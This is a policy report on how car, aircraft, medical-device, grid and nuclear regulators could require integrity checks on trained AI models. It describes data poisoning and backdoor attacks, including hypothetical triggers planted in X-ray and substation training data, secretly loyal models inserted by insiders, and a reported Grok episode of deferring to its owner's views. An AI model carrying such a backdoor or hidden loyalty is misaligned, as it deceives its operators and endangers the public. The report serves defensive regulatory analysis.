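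Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles and don't need government approval before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. The US belongs to a different UN agreement, under which each country decides how to put a global regulation into its own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country can decline to adopt one if it gives its reasons in writing. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and none of the 15 chapters it has suggested so far has cybersecurity in its title.

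### Aircraft software and the limits of code coverage

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approve each aircraft design. Both accept DO-178C, an industry standard known in Europe as ED-12C, as a way to show that software meets airworthiness requirements. Developers who follow it must control every version of the software. If engineers can reload the software while the aircraft is in service, the system also needs a way to detect a corrupted or incomplete load.

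EASA has required large aeroplanes to resist "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" since 2020. The FAA has imposed similar conditions on individual aircraft designs, and in August 2024 it proposed a permanent rule.

Under DO-178C, developers trace each piece of code to a written requirement and then test the code. For the most critical software, the tests must exercise every decision in the program and show that each condition can affect the result on its own. This finds forgotten branches and code that serves no stated purpose, where a programmer might hide a malicious exception.

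In a neural network, a developer could reach full coverage on the same test with a handful of inputs and learn almost nothing about what the weights do. The same few lines of code run for every unit, and they typically contain one decision, whether the unit's total is positive, which two inputs can exercise both ways. DO-178C has rules for data files that change how a program behaves, and a weights file could fall under them. But nobody can write down what an individual weight is for and check it against a requirement.

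Aviation's failure targets don't address tampering. Engineers generally have to show that a catastrophic failure will occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They can estimate that rate for parts that break at random, but not for a backdoor, because the attacker chooses which flight to trigger it on. EASA and the FAA therefore assess security separately.

### EASA's AI proposals and the FAA's roadmap

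EASA has developed a process called learning assurance to do for trained models what DO-178C does for code. The applicant sets requirements for the data, checks the datasets against them, trains the model and verifies it. The applicant then tests the model again in the form that will run on the aircraft, since compression or different hardware may change its outputs. EASA's 2024 concept paper also asks applicants to identify the security threats that machine learning introduces, such as data poisoning, and to verify that their defences work.

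That last step could amount to an origin check if EASA insists on real evidence. In November 2025, EASA began turning the ideas into rules with a proposal, NPA 2025-07. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the specifications to particular parts of aviation, such as aircraft design and air traffic control.

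A joint standard by SAE International and the European body EUROCAE, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is supposed to provide the engineering detail. The two bodies were still drafting it when EASA published its proposal. The first edition is meant for models that developers train in advance and then freeze, which makes tampering easier to detect because a frozen file has one correct hash.

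The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) makes the same distinction between "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It favours starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards where possible. The roadmap is not binding, but if a manufacturer asks to certify a learned system now, the FAA can set conditions for that specific design.

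An aircraft that fails an integrity check on the ground can stay there, but in the air, shutting down a suspect system may be more dangerous than leaving it on. The design therefore has to provide another way to fly safely. Certification rules require aircraft to warn the crew of unsafe system conditions, and a simpler backup controller can take over if the manufacturer has built one in. The manufacturer must report certain safety defects to the FAA within 24 hours, or to EASA within 72 hours. Either agency can then issue an airworthiness directive, which can ground every aircraft of the type until the problem is fixed.

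### Why the EU's AI Act reaches cars and aircraft indirectly

The AI Act puts product laws into two lists. Its high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by the first list, which included medical devices in the Act's original text. Almost none of the Act applies to products covered by the second, which includes cars and civil aircraft. Articles 102 to 109 instead amend the laws for those sectors. When the European Commission adopts new technical rules for AI safety components under those laws, it has to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account".

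Article 15(5), on resistance to tampering, is one of those requirements, so it creates no duty for a carmaker until the Commission writes something like it into vehicle law. The Act sets no deadline for this, and the Commission can write a different version into vehicle law because it only has to take the requirement into account. EASA's proposal is the clearest example so far of this process.

The arrangement makes practical sense because cars and aircraft already go through international approval systems, and a separate EU procedure could contradict them or make manufacturers prove the same thing twice. But the result is odd, because the substation model may have to meet Article 15 from December 2027, with the vendor checking its own compliance, while the article does not apply directly to a driverless car, which an independent authority examines.

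### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most moderate- and high-risk devices before sale, including most software that analyses scans. Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since March 2023, adds cybersecurity requirements for devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The manufacturer has to:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale;
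- maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device is secure, and provide updates;
- list the device's software components, including open-source ones.

These are legal duties, and the FDA can refuse an application that doesn't meet them. They apply to new applications, so a scanner that the FDA cleared in 2020 can stay on the market without meeting them until a change requires a new application. The component list must cover software, but Congress did not mention training data or model weights.

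Under the FDA's cybersecurity guidance, reviewers expect evidence that a medical device installs only updates it can authenticate, resists attempts to load older software and checks the integrity of its code while running. The device should also log security events and protect its essential functions even if an attacker has compromised part of it. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it has to persuade the reviewer that another approach is as good.

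In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that covers learned behaviour in more depth. The threats it lists include data poisoning and model evasion, and it describes what an application should contain on training data, testing and performance after sale. It is among the most direct of the sector documents for manufacturers on origin checks. However, it sets no minimum detection rate, and a manufacturer could satisfy much of the guidance by describing its controls on data access.

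### Planned model updates

Congress also lets manufacturers get advance approval for certain changes. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and the risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can retrain the model within those limits without a new application. FDA guidance from December 2024 covers how to collect new data, retrain, evaluate and release the update. A version that misses the agreed performance criteria should not go into use.

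Suppose a company sells a model that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays, and its FDA-approved plan allows yearly retraining on images from ten hospitals. An attacker at one hospital could plant a backdoor by adding a faint mark to some images and labeling them falsely. The retrained model would still pass the company's tests, so the company would release it under the plan without the FDA examining that version.

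The plans still help security because manufacturers must write down the acceptance test before they see the result. They also let a company replace a poisoned model quickly. The FDA could reduce the risk by requiring every plan to include a second reading of a random sample of new labels and a comparison of the old and new models' answers on images from each hospital.

Under FDA guidance, manufacturers that learn of a serious flaw after sale should tell customers within 30 days and fix it within 60. If the flaw could cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order a recall. In the meantime, hospitals need a safe alternative. For an X-ray model, this is usually a radiologist reading every image without it.

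### Power grids and the 15-minute test

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes reliability standards for the power grid in North America. Once the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves a standard, it is binding in the United States, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover cybersecurity.

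NERC's rules may not cover the fault detector. Their main category includes only equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. A model that warns of trouble days ahead probably falls outside that category, though it would probably be included if it could open circuit breakers. Even an advisory model may have to meet many of the requirements if it shares a protected network with covered equipment.

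The duties also depend on a site's impact, which the standards rate as high, medium or low. Large control centres are high impact. Substations are medium impact if they operate at 500 kilovolts or more, or at 200 kilovolts or more with enough important connections. Most other sites are low impact and have much lighter duties.

If an AI model can open breakers at a medium-impact substation, CIP-010-4, which took effect in October 2022, requires the utility to record a baseline configuration of the system's software. The baseline covers operating systems or firmware, installed applications, custom software, open network ports and security patches. The utility must authorise and document any changes to the baseline. Before installing most outside software, the utility must also verify who supplied the software and that nobody has altered it.

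This is an identity check, but with several gaps:

- The utility has to verify the software only if the supplier offers a way to do so. A vendor that publishes no hash or signature therefore frees its customers from the duty.
- The verification rule leaves out custom software, so it might not apply to a model that the utility trained itself.
- The baseline doesn't explicitly list weights or alarm thresholds. If the vendor sends new weights without changing the application's version number, the utility could argue that the baseline is the same.
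- Only high-impact systems need regular monitoring for unauthorised changes, which leaves out every substation.

Even for a control centre, the monitoring can be as rare as once every 35 days. If an intruder who didn't know the schedule changed a setting for five days, checks at that interval would have a one-in-seven chance of catching the change.

Another standard, CIP-013-2, requires utilities to have a plan for managing risks from suppliers. The plan must cover how the utility will verify the integrity of software and patches, and how vendors will tell it about security incidents and known flaws. The standard does not dictate contract terms. A utility could ask how a vendor checks its labelling firm, but CIP-013-2 does not require it to.

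No CIP standard deals specifically with learned behaviour. CIP-015-1, which FERC approved in June 2025, will add monitoring for unusual traffic inside protected networks, with deadlines in 2028 and 2030. This monitoring might reveal an intruder sending a new weights file across the network, but not the ripple, which arrives as an ordinary sensor reading.

CIP-010-4 requires the utility to document and investigate any unauthorised change that monitoring detects. It doesn't require the utility to switch anything off, which is sensible because doing so could cause a blackout. If the investigation reveals an incident that meets NERC's reporting criteria, the utility must report it within one hour.

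### Government advice on AI in industrial systems

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) fits the substation better than any of the binding rules because its advice isn't limited to large sites or to equipment that acts within 15 minutes. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA wrote the document with Australia's cybersecurity agency and partners in several other countries.

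The agencies advise operators to decide first whether a job needs AI. Operators should ask vendors what AI a product contains and where the model came from, test the product away from live equipment, and monitor it for changes in performance. People should remain responsible for safety decisions, and the agencies advise against using language models to make them. The plant should be able to keep running safely if the AI fails or engineers switch it off.

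All of this is close to embedded oversight, and the utility could copy much of it into a purchase contract. But it is voluntary and includes no detection rates or intervals. A vendor could claim to have followed it by answering every question about its model in general terms.

### Nuclear power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses each nuclear power plant, has a cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.54. It requires plants to protect the computers involved in safety, security and emergency response from attacks that would harm the integrity of "data and/or software". That wording is broad enough to cover model weights, settings and sensor readings. Plants must be able to detect, respond to and recover from attacks, and must report the most serious ones within an hour of discovery.

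The rule could cover a fault detector on a plant's main transformer if an attack on the detector could affect plant safety. An identical detector at a small substation nearby might not be subject to any binding security rule beyond the utility's general duties.

Nuclear regulators have not yet set specific requirements for trained models. In September 2024 the US, UK and Canadian regulators published joint principles on AI, which link the amount of assurance a system needs to its autonomy and to the consequences if it fails. By that measure, an advisory model backed up by independent relays needs less evidence than one that can trip a reactor.

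### Which regulator could act first?

| Sector | Who decides, and when | Identity check | Origin check | When a check fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars under UN rules | National approval authority, before sale | Yes, mainly for updates | Only through the general risk assessment | Restore the old software or enter a safe state after a failed update |
| Aircraft | EASA or the FAA, before service | Yes | Proposed by EASA | Warn the crew and use a backup; the regulator can ground the type |
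| US medical devices | FDA, usually before sale | Yes, through the law and guidance | In draft guidance | Reject the update and protect essential functions; the FDA can order a recall |
| North American grid | NERC and FERC, through audits of utilities | At larger sites, with gaps | No | Investigate, and report qualifying incidents within an hour |
| US nuclear plants | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, through the plant's licence | Yes, in general terms | Not specifically | Respond, recover and report serious attacks within an hour |

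The FDA is probably in the best position to add checks for models. Section 524B lets it add cybersecurity requirements by regulation. It may not need new regulations, because manufacturers already have to give reasonable assurance that a device is secure, and a reviewer can ask for evidence that the assurance covers the model. The main obstacle is expertise, since reviewers would have to judge backdoor tests that researchers still argue about.

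EASA and the FAA can also act without a new law by attaching special conditions to a design with unusual features. This would work well for the first few aircraft that use trained models in important roles, but the requirements could become inconsistent if each project negotiated its own backdoor test.

Regulation 155 requires each vehicle authority to tell the others what minimum performance levels it uses to judge manufacturers. If the authorities disagree, the UN working party settles on a common interpretation that all of them must follow. A single authority could therefore start asking for evidence about poisoned training data, and if the others agreed, this could become normal practice without an amendment to the regulation.

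For the substation, FERC can order NERC to write or change a standard, but it can't write one itself. FERC ordered the first supply-chain standard in July 2016, and utilities had to comply from October 2020. If FERC ordered a standard on AI models in January 2027, the same pace would have it take effect in about April 2031. NERC could close one gap sooner by advising its auditors to treat a model's weights and alarm threshold as part of the software baseline.

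## What would a testable requirement say, and would it be worth the cost?

Almost no regulator or standards body has set a pass mark for tampering with a trained model. The most developed proposal for the largest models is probably in Banerjee and Aarne's study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They argue that companies have a scale for how well they protect model weights from theft, and need one for integrity too.

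### Security levels for integrity

After interviewing more than 30 experts, the research organisation RAND (2024) defined the existing scale of five security levels. Each level lists safeguards that should stop a stronger class of attacker than the level below. Level 4 includes four independent layers of security, and level 5 includes eight. Level 5 is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, and RAND considers it impossible to achieve at present.

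RAND dealt only with theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and left integrity to others. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the levels to the know-how behind AI systems, but it is also about protecting secrets. Some of these safeguards also protect integrity, because an intruder who can't reach the weights can't change them. But stopping large amounts of data from leaving a building doesn't keep out false labels from a contractor.

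Banerjee and Aarne's further claim that no equivalent framework maps the threats to integrity goes too far. NIST's taxonomy covers many of them, and Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) have since sorted the weaknesses of generative AI into 31 classes in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*. Banerjee and Aarne are more convincing when they object to the lack of security levels. They want NIST to write three levels, based on RAND's top three classes of attacker.

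| Proposed level | Attackers | People | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| 2 | Many foreign intelligence agencies | About 100, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| 3 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000, over several years | Close to $1 billion |

An attacker's budget is a poor guide to the danger of data poisoning. The employee at the labelling firm who plants the ripple in the substation's training recordings spends almost nothing, while a well-funded intruder might never gain access to them. An integrity level should therefore also state what the attacker can reach, such as the training data, the training run or the signing keys.

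Banerjee and Aarne limit their proposals to the most advanced general-purpose models, to spare smaller developers the cost. That leaves out the substation model, for which NIST's planned control overlay for predictive AI is a better fit. In a January outline of the overlay, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation has already implemented the controls for moderate-impact systems, which include integrity checks.

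### Checks on infrastructure, data and models

For infrastructure, Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the running weights with a reference hash and requiring more than one person to approve each release. They also recommend saving a snapshot of the model at every training step, but warn that storage would be a bottleneck. The difficulty depends on the model's size. For a 50-megabyte fault detector trained in 100,000 steps, the weights alone would fill about 5 terabytes, which fits on a few disks. For a model with 5 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, the same number of snapshots would take a million terabytes.

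On data, they want developers to record every change to a dataset, keep copies that nobody can overwrite, and plant known-bad examples to check that their filters still work. They also calculate how accurate a filter has to be. Suppose about 287,000 poisoned tokens are enough to plant a backdoor, as in the experiments with 250 documents, and a filter removes 99.9% of poison. The attacker then has to plant about 287 million tokens. That is a lot of text, but only 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens that a 5-trillion-parameter model might train on. (This assumes that the experimental result holds for a model hundreds of times larger than any in the experiments.)

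They would test the model itself at every major stage of training, both by querying it and by examining its weights, and sign a record of each result. They consider querying alone inadequate.

### Four recommendations and their rivals

Banerjee and Aarne's first recommendation is that the US government test AI companies' defences by attacking them, with the companies' consent. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the infrastructure, and specialist firms would try to poison models on a separate test system. The precedent is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on critical infrastructure and military networks, and exposed serious weaknesses. The programme would start with one or two volunteers, and by its third year could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. The results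 would be classified, so customers would not learn how their supplier had done.

The other recommendations are the voluntary NIST levels, a centre where AI companies and security agencies would share information about attacks, and three new government research programmes, including one on detecting subverted models.

Mahmood (2026), in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, draws on their study but wants more to be mandatory. He would make protection against poisoning a condition of Pentagon contracts, and suggests that Congress impose minimum standards on all large AI developers within months. Those standards would also cover companies that don't sell to the Pentagon, but the short deadline would leave little time to agree on pass marks, so the first standards would probably be lists of procedures.

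*Conflict of Interest*, a response by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), objects to the choice of examiner. Every US agency now positioned to test these models belongs to the executive branch, which also awards contracts to the developers and controls their chip exports. That branch has little reason to look for models loyal to its own officials. The essay proposes an examiner that answers to Congress, and another version of it, FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, names the Government Accountability Office as a possible home for the examiner.

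In *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, Verma and Patel of the security company Trend Micro propose requiring the hubs where developers share models to have every upload signed and to keep an unalterable log of uploads and changes. They also propose a Model Artifact Trust Standard, which would add hashes of the weights, a fine-tuning history and backdoor test results to an existing inventory format.

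Compulsory signing would make it harder to swap a file unnoticed after upload, and the log would help investigators. Signing would not have stopped the fake OpenAI release on Hugging Face, because the attackers could have signed it with their own account. To be safe, a downloader would have had to check that the signature belonged to OpenAI. A hub that wants to prevent such impersonation should also verify the names of well-known publishers and warn users about lookalikes.

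### A requirement for the substation model

The utility's engineers could not use any of these proposals to decide whether to accept a particular fault detector. A requirement they could use for that decision could contain the six tests below. The pass marks are illustrative, and a regulator should run a pilot before setting them.

| What to measure | When and by whom | Pass mark | If it fails | Can today's methods do it? |
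| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the computer refuse altered files? | Outside laboratory, before approval and after changes to the loading software | Refuses 100 altered copies, an unsigned copy and an old version | Don't install | Yes |
| Do the weights and settings in memory match the approved ones? | The device, at a random moment in every minute | Every check matches | Alert engineers, mark outputs as unverified, reload the approved files | Yes, unless an intruder controls the device |
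| Do training labels match repair records? | The utility, at each retraining | No unexplained mismatch | Vendor corrects the labels and retrains | Yes for false labels, no for poison with correct labels |
| Do the declared data and code produce this model? | Laboratory, at each retraining, with a seed the vendor didn't choose | Same hash | Reject until the vendor explains the difference | Yes for small models |
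| Can a scan find backdoors? | Laboratory, at each retraining | Finds 45 of 50 planted backdoors, with at most 2 false alarms on 50 clean copies, and none in the real model | Investigate any backdoor it reports; if it misses too many planted ones, treat the scan as inconclusive | Only for the kinds of trigger planted |
| Does the monitor notice altered readings? | Outside team, once a year and after changes to the monitor | Flags 285 of 300 test attacks, with at most one false alarm a week | Repair the monitor and inspect equipment more often | Only for the kinds of attack tested |

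The two tests with planted attacks need the most caution. If a scan finds 45 of 50 backdoors, its true detection rate could be as low as about 79%. Nobody appears to have published results for backdoor scanners on fault detectors, so the pass mark might be too easy or impossible to reach.

The vendor and the laboratory should keep the exact model, training data, code, random seed and raw test results for as long as the model is in service. They should also deposit hashes of these records with an outside party on the day of approval, so that nobody can later replace the evidence undetected.

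Keeping the training data also allows another test. Banerjee suggests running a finished model on its entire training dataset and looking for misbehaviour, since poisoned examples often contain the trigger. The utility could list every recording that the model labelled "normal" but that led to a repair. If the vendor had 5,000 recordings of faults and the model normally misses 2% of them, the list should contain about 100. Several hundred more, all with the same faint ripple, would stand out. For a large language model, this test would take a lot of computing, and the auditor might need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

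The requirement should not include the sentence "the model shall contain no backdoors", because no laboratory could test it.

### Techniques, outcomes and who does the testing

A rule can require a technique, such as signing files in the OpenSSF format, or an outcome, such as refusing all altered files. RAND's levels connect the two by listing the safeguards that experts expect to stop a given attacker, but RAND stresses that the levels don't determine which outcomes an organisation should aim for.

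For the identity check, it makes sense to prescribe a technique, because the method is mature and the utility's software has to be able to read the vendor's signature. For backdoors, it is better to prescribe an outcome, because the best method depends on the model and may change within a year. However, vendors can prepare for an outcome test. TrojAI's detectors often did poorly outside the contest their makers had tuned them for, so the laboratory should keep its planted triggers secret and change them for every test.

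A vendor can reasonably declare for itself that altered files won't load, because the utility can check this within minutes by altering one bit. Self-declaration is much weaker for the training data, because the vendor holds the evidence, pays for any retraining and loses sales if it finds a problem. Random outside audits could make cheating unprofitable, but only with heavy penalties. If skipping the label check saves a vendor $50,000 and auditors examine one vendor in ten, the penalty has to exceed $500,000 even if an audit always exposes the cheating.

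### Objections to compulsory checks

Engineers at the utility who see a certificate may trust the model more than the tests justify, especially if few of them read the list of triggers that the laboratory planted. Clear wording helps a little, but it would be safer to keep the same fallback however well the model does, with independent protective relays and continued inspections.

Rules could also keep requiring methods that researchers have already defeated. Banerjee and Aarne point to a recent attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. RAND expected its AI-specific advice to change rapidly. The best solution is to put the duty to test in the law and the test methods in an annex that expires after, say, two years. Someone would still have to pay experts to revise the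 annex, and if the agency let it lapse, the utility would have no test.

Good evidence supports the objection about access. RAND warns that thieves can take a less secure copy of the weights however well the company guards the original, and some of its experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people. Every laboratory that receives the substation model is another place to steal it from. But a laboratory only needs to read the weights, not change them, and can do so on the vendor's premises. RAND notes that restricted interfaces can ease much of the conflict between security and useful work. Comparing hashes before and after the visit would show whether the testers had altered anything.

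FAI argues that a developer may shape a model to please a powerful evaluator without being asked. Technical limits on access don't address this risk, so the laboratory should have no other power over the vendor's business.

Small firms and open-source developers could face bills that large companies would barely notice. A volunteer who publishes a model for free can't pay for 50 planted backdoors. Exempting small developers, as Banerjee and Aarne do, solves this but lets an untested model into a substation. It would be fairer to let anyone publish a model but require companies to get it tested before installing it in critical equipment. This might still push utilities towards large vendors that have already paid for the tests.

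Frequent updates mainly complicate the origin checks. For the identity check, the vendor signs each release and the utility approves a new hash, which software can largely automate. Repeating the label audit, the training run and the backdoor scan every week would be impractical. The utility could instead accept retrained models twice a year and allow urgent repairs in between, each followed by a full test. A model that keeps learning while in use has no stable reference hash, and Banerjee and Aarne call for more research on how to verify one. Until a method exists, a substation should use a model that stays fixed between releases.

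### When the developer or a senior insider makes the change

Most of these defences assume the vendor is honest. Banerjee and Aarne single out senior executives because they can override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access and influence internal reviews. In a follow-up, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee adds that leaders and technical chiefs will be among the last people automation replaces at AI companies, so they will keep this access longest.

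There is no confirmed case of an executive planting a backdoor. But *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that in July 2025, users found that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended, and outsiders could not check whether it was. Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which Banerjee and Aarne cite as a warning about unaccountable power, is a clearer precedent. The company's cars contained software that recognised official tests and reduced pollution only during them.

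If the substation vendor's chief executive holds the signing key, a valid signature doesn't rule out a secret change. Other checks can still detect the change, depending on when the executive makes it.

| Check | Change made before approval | Change made after approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor's signature | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| Hash that the utility recorded | Doesn't help | Exposes any change to the files |
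| Comparing hashes with other customers | Exposes a special copy made for one utility | Exposes a special update for one utility |
| Labels checked against the utility's own repair records | Exposes false labels | Only at the next retraining |
| Training run repeated by a laboratory | Exposes undeclared data or altered weights | Only at the next retraining |
| Second vendor's model | May disagree when the backdoor acts | May disagree when the backdoor acts |
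| Independent relays | Limit the damage | Limit the damage |

The utility's own repair records are especially useful because the vendor can't rewrite them. Each release could also be required to have two signatures, one from the vendor and one from the laboratory, with each organisation holding its own key. This would stop an executive from releasing a changed model alone, though the laboratory might still sign a model whose backdoor it had missed.

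Checks that only query the model are weak here, since Lamerton and Roger found that such audits failed unless the auditor already knew whom the model favoured. Banerjee replies that the list of plausible beneficiaries is short, with about 25 high-priority names for a leading AI company, or 500 to 2,000 if it includes technical staff. For a fault detector, the obvious suspects are equipment manufacturers. If the model misses 2% of faults overall but 12 out of 100 in one manufacturer's transformers, chance would produce a result that bad less than once in 100,000 tries. That manufacturer's equipment might be harder to judge, so the utility should investigate before accusing anyone. A backdoor for a single transformer would not show up in these figures.

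Banerjee also recommends having models from several companies check each other, because one person is unlikely to have corrupted them all. He doubts this will keep working if one company pulls far ahead, since no comparable model would be left to check its models.

People inside the company may notice tampering that no outside test can detect. Mahmood proposes legal protection for employees who report security weaknesses at AI companies. That protection would matter most when employees would normally report a secret change to the person making it.

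### What the checks would cost

Published figures cover mainly the least burdensome checks, such as hashing a model during download and hardware attestation, which each reduce speed by less than 3%. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of their measures impose "significant productivity taxes" but give no figures. RAND found that cost and effort rise significantly from one security level to the next. Nobody appears to have published what it would cost to audit an industrial model's labels, repeat its training or test it with planted backdoors.

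A utility can still work out how likely an attack would have to be for a check to be worth its cost. If the check costs C a year and would prevent a fraction d of attacks that each cause a loss L, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of an attack is above C/(dL). Suppose a successful attack costs $10 million in damage and lost power. This figure and those below are invented for illustration.

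| Checks | Yearly cost to the utility | Share of attacks prevented | Break-even chance of an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity checks | $2,000 | 50% | 1 in 2,500 |
| Origin checks, paid for alone | $200,000 | 30% | 1 in 15 |
| Origin checks, shared by 50 utilities | $4,000 | 30% | 1 in 750 |

The chance of tampering is unknown, but identity checks are cheap enough to require at any substation that relies on a model. Origin checks make sense if a laboratory tests each version once for all its buyers, since they all run the same weights and one backdoor could affect them all. A utility that commissions its own model would have to pay the full cost of testing, and for a single small site the money would probably be better spent on relays and inspections.
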